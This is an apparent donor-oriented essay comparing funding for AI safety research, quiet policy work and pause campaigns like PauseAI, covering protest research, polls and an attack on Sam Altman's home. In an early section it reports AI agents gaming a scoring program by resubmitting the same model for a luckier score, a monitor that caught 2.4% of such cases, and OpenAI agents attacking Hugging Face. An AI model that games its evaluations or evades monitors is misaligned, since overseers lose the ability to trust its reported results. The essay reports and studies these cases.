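Research can also use very large sums because computing power is so expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it expects to need more money for still more computing power or staff. A recent experiment suggests that donors may soon get much more research for their money, though only research of a certain kind.

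In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct bad behaviour in other models. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellows programme. The three researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents saw each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

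A separate program scored each attempt by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, which is zero if any result is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing the easy tests and ignoring a hard one.

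The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been told about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Some of this progress was partial, however. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The humans submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A donor who pays human researchers should be more worried that agents that started from a human's idea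 did no better than agents that chose their own.

The costs are far apart. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human $150.

1. Five agents working for 48 hours cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960.
2. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 hours on one advanced chip. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, that is $300.
3. The total is $1,260, about the same as eight hours of one researcher's time, which cost $1,200.

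PauseAI's smallest proposed budget, $300,000, would pay for more than 200 such runs, or for one researcher for a year at $150 an hour. The cost of the runs doesn't include the work people did to design the system and choose the tests.

For a donor, this weakens the case for paying people to devise fixes for failures that are already easy to measure and strengthens the case for paying them to build the tests, since agents need tests to tell whether a fix works. But it gives little support to the idea that safety research needs enormous sums, because working through all ten failures at these prices costs less than $13,000, which any AI company can afford without philanthropic funding.

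The experiment left out most of the expensive problems. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a system much smarter than its overseers is hiding its intentions. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and that some failures may appear only when a system works by itself for days. Each attempt to fix them would then be slow and costly. They worry that safety could therefore improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to measure.

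The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection might be caught less often, so a donor who pays for automated research should expect to spend part of the budget on people who check it.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. The early version had already had some safety training, so not all of the 65% was due to the agent's work. Still, the result is encouraging for people who hope each generation of AI can help make the next one safe.

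### Work that companies would pay for anyway

The most obvious objection to funding technical research is that AI companies already do a lot of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving out of universities, partly because training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips and a large team of engineers. Companies have both, and a donor who funds work that a company was already going to do mostly saves the company money.

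Several of the ten failures in the Anthropic experiment annoy or endanger paying customers. A business won't buy an assistant that invents facts or obeys a stranger's instructions hidden in an email, so companies would probably work on these problems even without philanthropic funding. They have much less reason to develop ways to verify treaties, or to publish evidence that their own product is unsafe.

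Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about how the work would look. Some people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is one anonymous account, but it comes from someone who went through the process, and it suggests that donors could fund research that company researchers avoid or can't publish.

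OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes part of the same case. The company gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports the company saying that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. OpenAI wanted some work to remain useful if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the programme's other backers. The companies themselves say independent research adds something, but they already fund some of it.

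### Research that speeds up AI or makes it look safe

Safety research can make AI more useful, which can attract more investment to the race to build it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Donor-funded projects can also turn into businesses. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. Theorem started as a research non-profit and is now a start-up with commercial investors.

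The method in the Anthropic experiment is also not limited to safety. The agents raised whatever scores they were given, under a rule against significant losses of ability. A company could give them tests of programming skill instead.

The critic from OpenAI thought that society couldn't reliably separate safety work from work that makes AI more powerful. He argued that safety researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove their work didn't make AI more powerful, just as renewable energy researchers would make no progress if they could emit no carbon. Another Forum user answered that the risks aren't equal, because developing safety methods too early does no harm, while developing powerful systems before those methods exist does a great deal. Neither measured how much safety research has sped up AI. A cautious donor can favour work that is hard to sell, such as tests for dangerous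 abilities, and avoid work whose main effect is a better product.

Companies can also use research to improve their image, which Transformer calls safety-washing. A company warns that AI could be catastrophic, then presents its own safety research as the reason to let it build the technology first. Donors can partly avoid this by funding independent institutes, which can publish findings that embarrass the companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Protesters could have drawn more attention to the attack, but they would have had far more trouble working out what the agents had done.

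### Whether research lacks money

Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that the field remained underfunded. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to slow climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That comparison is already out of date. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, that alone will equal between a fifteenth and a ninth of the climate figure.

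Coefficient Giving says its AI safety funding is now limited by a shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in spring 2026, it estimated that each new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, it said, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

A commenter who had helped choose grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five groups, including the research organisations METR and Apollo, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He asked why a much larger funder couldn't support groups like these when SFF's temporary recommenders did so after a month or two of work.

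The reply gave four reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, have useful plans that fell below the funder's standard, have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for somebody to look at its application. A smaller donor can help in every case but the second, sometimes faster than the largest funder. In the second case, the largest funder has looked at the plans and thinks other projects are better, which is a reason for caution.

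Coefficient Giving told outside donors in 2025 that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones it made with Good Ventures' money. One reason was that some groups want no more than half their income from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give another. Coefficient Giving was looking for donors when it made this estimate, which predates the sharp increase in spending and covered policy groups as well as research.

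Funding for training may also favour research too heavily. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argued that almost all the programmes for newcomers look for research talent, although leaders in the field broadly agree that other roles are harder to fill. He cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who named leadership, policy expertise and media work as more neglected. The bias reinforces itself because graduates of research programmes find it easier to show employers that they care about the cause, so they also get jobs in management and policy for which other people might be better suited. The survey was small, and Clay had a personal reason to think the system selects the wrong people, since he had spent six months applying to fellowships without success.

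Many people want to become technical safety researchers. Applications to the MATS training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The programme must be turning away some people who would do good work, and more money could train them. But they would need managers, founders and grantmakers, whom the field finds harder to recruit. A donor who wants more research may get more of it by funding someone who can run a laboratory than by training another ten researchers.

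## The case against pause campaigns and for quiet policy work

Most donors who prefer research to campaigning think a gift to PauseAI would achieve little. Some critics think it could do harm, because a pause that governments designed badly might make a catastrophe more likely. If the campaign would do harm, its low cost and lack of other funding are not reasons to support it.

An invented example shows how a campaign with a good goal can do harm on average. Suppose a large gift adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a sound global treaty, worth 100 units, and 10 points to the chance of a botched national pause, which costs 30 units. Its expected value is

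0.02 × 100 − 0.10 × 30 = −1

If the botched pause did only 10 units of harm, the same gift would be worth +1. The dispute is therefore more about what governments would do instead of agreeing to a good treaty, and how bad that would be, than about whether a good treaty would help.

### The pause debate of September 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on pausing AI. Nearly everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but nobody defended the six-month pause that FLI's open letter had asked for that March. Companies needed about that long to prepare their next big model anyway. Some participants wanted to pause only just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted a pause until a regulator was in place, or a complete stop. Elmore argued for taking the case to the public.

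*AI pause will likely backfire*, by the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), drew the most replies. She first argued that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, and that a pause would leave them with nothing better than GPT-4. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that she thought had mostly failed.

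She was also optimistic about existing methods. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, so she expected training to remove hidden bad motives. Several commenters doubted this because, they said, nobody could yet distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has only learned to behave well in training.

Her second argument concerned the end of a pause. Most proposals would stop the training of large models but not the development of better chips. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of t years, a dollar would buy

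2^(t / 2.5)

times as much. That is 1.15 times after six months, 3 times after four years and 16 times after ten. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, companies could use the whole gain immediately, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to find and fix its faults. This is called a hardware overhang.

Governments could lift the ban gradually, but Belrose replied that progress would still be faster than usual. If they phased out a ten-year pause over five years, the computing power that companies could use per dollar would rise 64-fold in that time, or about 2.3-fold a year, compared with 1.3-fold without a pause. The overhang is thus a serious objection only to a long pause. The calculation assumes that chips would improve just as fast during a pause, which is doubtful, since a pause would probably cut orders for the most advanced ones.

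Third, Belrose argued that a pause would push research underground or to countries with looser rules. She doubted that every important country would join, since each could gain so much by staying out. She opposed even a global pause because she thought the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

Others in the debate found the fear of tyranny far-fetched. International treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or don't comply, and the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer worked without a world government. Belrose also put the burden of proof on people who want a pause, because governments don't pause most technologies. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a global catastrophe, and thought the main question was whether other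 countries would join.

### What has changed since the debate

Some of Belrose's premises are now out of date. A pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, including some that can do parts of safety research themselves, so the comparison with the years before GPT-3 no longer fits. Her broader point still holds for faults that appear only in systems nobody has built yet.

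She also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. Such confidence is harder to justify now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. A chatbot's polite answers under supervision are weak evidence of how agents will behave when they work alone for days.

The evidence on China is mixed, because a government can worry about losing control of AI and still build it as fast as possible. Da Rui and Fournes note that in 2025 China added loss of control to the risks tracked in its official AI safety framework, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk. They also mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for a network of data centres.

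Anthropic has since said publicly that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI, so the idea of a pause is less fringe than it was in 2023. But no government has imposed one, so nobody knows whether it would lead to illegal laboratories or drive researchers abroad, as Belrose predicted.

### A pause that binds only the careful

The companies and countries that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. If they stop while others continue, the least careful developers catch up. A company with a one-year lead can spend up to a year on safety work before it loses that lead. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely.

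She also expected companies to exploit the legal definition, for example by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently. PauseAI's 2024 proposal partly covered this, because it also included any system expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. But somebody would have to predict those abilities before the system was trained, which is difficult.

PauseAI replies that it never asks for one country to pause alone. But it can't control what compromise politicians offer in return, and a parliament under pressure from voters can pass a national law much sooner than the world can agree on a treaty. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a defender of a temporary pause saw it as a stop-gap on the way to stronger international rules, and Belrose asked whether it would be worse than no pause if those rules never came.

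A treaty could reduce this danger by taking effect only once enough important countries had ratified it. Governments could then negotiate without putting themselves at a disadvantage. A donor could ask PauseAI whether it would oppose a national pause that lacked such a condition.

Even some committed supporters think a treaty is unlikely. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a volunteer in Australia said he had initially put the chance at about 15%, on gut feeling. Recent events had raised his estimate, but it was still nowhere near 50%.

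### Party politics and general hostility to AI

Belrose predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue, and that the people arguing over it would know little about the state of safety research. Campaigners share part of this fear. De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that his own movement must avoid this "at all costs". He wants to appeal to both parties.

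Avoiding publicity doesn't guarantee political neutrality either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a former Biden official who told Politico that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are the devil. The industry's super PACs have also made AI an election issue without protesters' involvement. A mass campaign could still make the issue more partisan if one party adopted it.

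A second fear is that the movement will grow by attracting people with other complaints about AI. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a broad AI safety movement would resort to crude slogans and push unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm such an alliance, and said the two sides already disagree about the water use of data centres. Cathy Rogers, who has studied social movements for the research group Social Change Lab, thinks technical and policy people underestimate what the public can understand.

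The OpenAI employee who defended technical research on the Forum feared that activists would come to oppose researchers' useful safety work because it makes AI companies look responsible, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Another user replied that a good outcome was just as easy to imagine, since environmental campaigners had also helped direct a lot of money into clean technology. Neither had much evidence about AI, but the concern applies directly to donors who want to fund both research and protest.

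Industry could also take over a movement's political force. One reader of da Rui and Fournes relayed this worry from a group chat where someone had cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, as an agency that the industry had captured. If AI companies captured a safety agency, the campaign might leave them more powerful than before. Another reader replied that any attempt at regulation runs this risk, including one negotiated in private. The first reader agreed but thought private talks had some natural protection.

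PauseAI thinks its single, concrete demand protects it, because a company can more easily claim to support "AI safety" than a ban on its own next model. A director of its Australian chapter described one small test, in which a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines that would consider companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of chapter representatives, someone with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use the guidelines to improve their image, and gave examples of greenwashing.

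### Losing access to officials and companies

Quiet policy work depends on trust between experts and the people they advise. Leicht argues that a popular movement puts reasonable safety organisations at risk of being associated with protesters whom officials see as cranks. An official may not distinguish a think tank from a protest group when both warn that AI could kill everyone.

The clearest evidence of such damage concerns relations within the AI safety community. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes, one man complained that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him on social media for attending a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said she had also attacked staff of the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and that this made it hard for people like him to work with her group. Two employees of PauseAI US defended her for telling people that it is wrong to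 work for AI companies. Another reader went through her posts and liked much of what he found.

PauseAI has no control over what Elmore writes, but it shares a name with her organisation. As one commenter pointed out, the public will probably credit or blame both groups for what either does, whatever their legal relationship.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought PauseAI's main weakness was its low reputation. A statement on superintelligence from FLI had won much more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes replied that PauseAI had less reach, not a worse reputation, and that FLI had spent $17 million in 2024. But he conceded that people such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position.

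Protest groups can still get meetings with at least some politicians, as the briefings by PauseAI's German chapter in the Bundestag show. Nobody has counted the meetings that other organisations have lost because of campaigners, and officials who decline an invitation rarely explain why.

### The threat and the attack in San Francisco

In November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown because of a threat purportedly made by an activist. Transformer reported that he was allegedly a senior member of Stop AI, the civil-disobedience group, though details were still emerging. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

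A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he threw the bomb and then threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill everyone inside, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). They also say he was carrying a document listing AI executives' names and addresses.

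WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the suspect has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson and also faces federal charges. Court filings attribute to him writings that warned of "impending extinction". His lawyer said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger from AI, had been in a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that point no court had decided whether he threw the bomb or what his motive was.

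The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) describes a separate incident two days after the fire. The two people arrested reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said the suspect had joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had never taken part in its campaigns or events. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does after a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

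Most of this account comes from PauseAI, which has an interest in playing down the connection. But investigators can check it, and the group volunteered the awkward detail about the deleted messages. Goldman reported that Stop AI also condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

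Critics worry that a campaign about extinction will sooner or later reach someone who acts on it violently. Transformer describes how a radicalised young man might reason that burning down an executive's house is the lesser evil if superintelligence would kill everyone. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people with no group to join have nobody urging restraint. The man charged with this attack had access to PauseAI's forum for two years, though he apparently never became involved in its work. If the charges are true, that access did not prevent the attack, but one case can't show whether such groups make violence more or less likely overall.

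An attack can also discredit peaceful campaigners. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reported that a US attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. Public concern about AI kept growing that summer, so the attack does not seem to have turned voters against the cause. Its effect on officials is unknown.

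### What quiet policy work has achieved

Quiet policy work has results that no pause campaign can match. Transformer credits the insider approach with three of them.

- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made AI developers subject to transparency requirements.
- The British government's AISI hired leading technical staff, began testing companies' models and inspired similar institutes in other countries.
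- The EU's AI Act of 2024 included transparency rules and requirements for adversarial testing that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had supported.

Much of this proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the duties for high-risk systems would now start in December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

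AISI still exists, but it has relied on companies to let it test their models. Da Rui and Fournes say that Google DeepMind did not give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The *Time* article about PauseAI UK's open letter made this public. A couple of months after the letter, Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, but it suggests that public pressure may help an institute that insiders created.

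The commenter from CeSIA challenged PauseAI's view that politicians need public pressure. He pointed out that the US executive had banned Anthropic's Fable model without a visible public campaign, and suggested that whoever in the AI safety community had contacts in the White House might have much more influence. Fournes agreed that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public support. But he replied that another president can reverse such a decision as quickly as it was made, and that a lasting international pause would need broader backing.

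The fate of Biden's order supports Fournes. But donors needn't stop funding quiet policy work, because laws are harder to reverse than executive orders, and somebody has to draft them. Quiet work also has a limited downside. When Trump rescinded the order, the United States lost its benefits but was hardly worse off than if Biden had never signed it. A failed pause, by contrast, might leave dangerous companies ahead of careful ones. Donors who worry most about doing harm therefore have a good reason to prefer quiet work, even if they expect many of its gains to disappear.

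Quiet policy work also has drawbacks. Transformer argues that by excluding the public for years, the AI safety community left a gap that lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals now fill. It cites a survey of 17 AI safety experts whose main complaints about their own community included that it was too insular.

### How well PauseAI's safeguards work

Da Rui and Fournes published a table of ways in which their movement could fail. Besides crowding out other work, it covers four dangers.

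| Danger | PauseAI's safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The West pauses and China wins | Asks only for a binding treaty; plans chapters in Asia | Governments may prefer a national pause |
| The public sees the group as against technology | Positive messages; distance from general anti-AI groups | A broad movement needs allies with other concerns |
| Chapters drift or outsiders capture them | Charter, code of conduct and a licence that the head office can withdraw | The head office does not yet control all the chapters' websites and accounts |
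| Violent people attach themselves to the movement | A rule of nonviolence; a public break with anyone who advocates violence | Anyone can join the public Discord server |

The table has no row for party polarisation, although da Rui and Fournes discuss it elsewhere and promise to use language that works across the political mainstream. Lost access to officials is also missing, which is a bigger gap because PauseAI says its work complements that of the policy experts who could lose that access.

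The charter requires chapters to accept the same values, mission, public positions and messaging guidance. Chapters can add to these but not contradict them. National press requests go to the communications director, and every member signs the code of conduct. These are sensible rules for a federation run largely by volunteers. Their main weakness is that control over websites and social media accounts is incomplete, so a chapter that lost its licence could keep publishing to the same followers.

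The rules also cover little of what chapters leave out, so a chapter can drift from the founders' purpose without contradicting any document. An AI safety researcher who attended the London march in February 2026 said that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned extinction. The researcher also disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that people at the closing assembly had come to agree on a pause, saying that the organisers had settled on that demand beforehand and that people at the tables just listed their concerns.

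Nothing da Rui and Fournes say about the charter suggests that it applies to PauseAI US. PauseAI therefore can't use its own rules to settle the complaints about Elmore, even though the complaints affect its reputation in the United States.

PauseAI's rule of nonviolence has had one serious test, the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI responded with the steps set out in its table, which is probably about as much as an open organisation can do. However, the rule works mainly after the event. PauseAI can break with someone who advocates violence, but it can't tell a person who keeps such plans to himself from any other visitor to the forum.

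PauseAI's best reply to its critics is that public anger about AI will grow with or without it. The commenter from CeSIA also thought that a public movement was unavoidable, and that if PauseAI didn't lead it, another group would, perhaps over jobs or copyright. Opposition to data centres and the online applause for the attack on Altman's home suggest that there is already plenty of anger outside AI safety groups.

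If that is right, a donor should compare PauseAI with the movement that would otherwise take its place, which might be less peaceful and care less about extinction. That addresses much of the worry about drift and violence, but not the worry about a badly designed pause. An angry public with no clear demand might get a tax on data centres or a job-protection law. PauseAI is trying to turn the same anger into support for a pause, which a government could still design badly.

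## Whether campaigns and political spending have changed policy

No campaign has yet achieved PauseAI's goal, since no government has paused AI development. Smaller changes have followed campaigners' work, such as a company altering its practice or a candidate winning an election, but a donor needs to know how many of these would have happened anyway. The best-measured evidence on the effects of campaigning comes from older movements.

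### Using rain to study protest

Big protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. If a town has a large rally and later votes the way the protesters wanted, the rally may have changed minds, or the town may already have been leaning that way. Researchers can use rain to separate these explanations. Rain keeps some people at home, and it falls on towns regardless of their politics, so researchers can compare towns where it rained on the day of the protest with similar towns that stayed dry.

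Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people attend a rally in the average dry town and 600 in the average wet one. At the next election the protesters' party gets 60,000 votes in the dry town and 59,200 in the wet one. The effect of each extra protester is then

(60,000 − 59,200) / (1,000 − 600) = 2 votes

This works only if the rain didn't affect the vote in any other way, which is easy to believe when the election comes more than a year later.

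*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, the local movement grew stronger, public opinion moved towards its positions, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Each extra protester added well over one Republican vote. Members of Congress with large rallies in their districts also later voted more conservatively.

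Some effects take much longer, too long for a donor who expects dangerous AI within five years. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, studied the first Earth Day, a day of environmental events across the United States in April 1970. Places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for environmental protection ten to twenty years later, and more carbon monoxide in the air.

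Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 in *Agenda Seeding*. Democratic presidential candidates won 1.6% to 2.5% more of the vote in counties near peaceful protests. Using differences in rainfall to study the unrest after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, he estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%.

These results are hard to apply to PauseAI. Researchers mostly study protests that became famous, so the published effects are probably larger than those of a typical march. Neighbouring towns also share their weather, so hundreds of apparent comparisons may come from a few rainstorms. PauseAI drew about 300 people in London, while the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands. People persuaded by the Tea Party could also vote Republican, but no major British party promises the treaty PauseAI wants.

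Social Change Lab wrote in a 2025 report on AI advocacy, quoted in Transformer, that movements may be "particularly well-suited" to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, said the climate movement gained from having groups with different tactics, from local protest to shareholder activism, all trying to limit warming. She wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on one goal, since they range from screenwriters to people who live near data centres. This is informed advice drawn from other movements, but it doesn't give donors an estimate of what an AI campaign achieves.

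Experiments on messages leave a similar gap. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether reading about existential risk made people worry, but not whether it made them act. PauseAI could test this by sending a message about a pause to 5,000 randomly chosen supporters and its usual newsletter to 5,000 others, then counting how many in each group contacted a politician. If 3% of the first group did so and 2% of the second, the message would have led about 50 more people to contact a politician. Donors would learn more from such a trial than from a total of emails sent.

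### PauseAI's results, one at a time

Each result that PauseAI claims can be judged by whether it would have happened without PauseAI and whether it changed what a government or company did.

| Result | PauseAI's part in the event | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| London march, February 2026 | Clear, though shared with another group | None known |
| European Parliament conference, February 2026 | Clear | None yet |
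| UK letter to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Clear | One possible change in company practice |
| Westminster debate on AI safety, December 2025 | Substantial | None known |
| Email campaigns | Clear | Unknown |

PauseAI UK organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the existing harms of AI, and each supplied about half of the 300 marchers. PauseAI UK considers the march a success in building a coalition and attracting press coverage, but does not claim that it changed policy. Da Rui and Fournes treat protests mainly as a way to show politicians how many people care and how much. By that standard, the turnout was modest for a city of nine million.

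PauseAI UK estimates, very roughly, that attendance at its protests doubles every seven months. It hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. At that rate the wait from February 2026 would be

log₂(1,000,000 / 300) × 7 ≈ 82 months

or almost seven years. The chapter expects a smaller AI disaster to bring people in faster, and that may happen, but ordinary growth would be too slow for anyone who thinks the danger is close.

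The European Parliament conference grew out of PauseAI's London PauseCon in June 2025. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who attended, was inspired to start and pay for the next PauseCon, in Brussels, which ended with the conference. PauseAI can fairly claim credit for bringing the speakers together, but less for what they said. Brando Benifei, for example, argued that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act could be extended to systems that companies use only internally, but he helped write the act and may have held that view already. Several participants have since met their own members of the European Parliament. If one of those members proposes such a change and credits a meeting, PauseAI will have much better evidence of its influence.

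The letter to Google DeepMind is the PauseAI action most likely to have changed a company's behaviour. It caused AISI's early access to Gemini 3 Pro only if Google would otherwise have withheld that model, as it had withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro. But AISI may already have been negotiating for access, or Google may have considered the newer model riskier, and nobody can rule out these explanations from two models at one company. A statement from Google or AISI staff could help, as could a comparison with companies that the letter did not criticise.

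Some politicians who signed the letter later spoke in the Westminster debate. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches, so its influence on the debate is unusually easy to trace. However, such debates do not end in a binding vote.

The chapter has since proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a channel for telling AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. This is a much smaller request than a treaty, but if it succeeded, it would be easier to credit to the chapter, because few other groups will have asked for it, whereas hundreds want "stronger AI regulation".

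PauseAI reports how many emails were sent in its campaigns, but this doesn't show whether politicians read them or changed a vote. The best-known outcome followed PauseAI US's letter-writing campaign against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. Attorneys general from 40 states and territories had also opposed it, as had many other groups. The letters may have helped persuade senators to abandon the idea, but after so lopsided a vote, nobody can show that one group's letters were decisive.

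### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

Soon after FLI's open letter in 2023, YouGov and Rethink Priorities found that most Americans favoured an AI pause. PauseAI either didn't exist yet or was only weeks old. Campaign groups therefore didn't create that majority, although they may have helped to maintain it.

| When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Americans, YouGov | 58% to 61% favoured a pause |
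| 2023 | Americans, Rethink Priorities | 51% favoured a pause |
| 2025 | British public, Ada Lovelace Institute | 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023 |
| Autumn 2026 | Americans, national poll | Nearly 80% favoured slowing or stopping AI development |
| Autumn 2026 | American voters, David Shor | 80% thought widespread job losses likely within five to ten years |
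| November 2026 | American voters, NBC exit poll | Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good |

The questions differ too much for the results to show a trend. "Slowing or stopping" is a broader choice than a pause, so the rise from 51% to nearly 80% may be partly due to the wording. Mowshowitz took the 80% figure from a social media post by Polymarket, a betting site, so it is weaker evidence than the exit poll. He also cites Shor's finding that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI even after being reminded of the risk from China.

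How much voters care about AI is harder to measure than what they think of it. In Shor's ranking, AI came only 22nd of 39 issues after Coxon's resignation. Weeks later, 56% of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But a voter can call many issues a major factor, and the exit poll included data centres, which raise local worries about electricity bills and land. Shor's ranking is more useful to a politician who wants to know whether AI could lose her a seat.

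### The campaigners and the incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation explain the jump in public attention better than any campaign does. The American radio programme Marketplace reported that people in the San Francisco Bay Area had discussed losing control of AI for years, but that the subject reached the national conversation only after the attack, the resignation and warnings from other insiders. One interviewee had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI.

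Shor found that AI gained as much importance to voters in the week Coxon resigned as in the whole previous year. Even if campaigners had caused all of the previous year's rise and kept having the same effect each week, they would account for only about 1/52, or 2%, of that week's jump. On this rough estimate, something else caused the other 98%, and the incidents are the obvious candidates.

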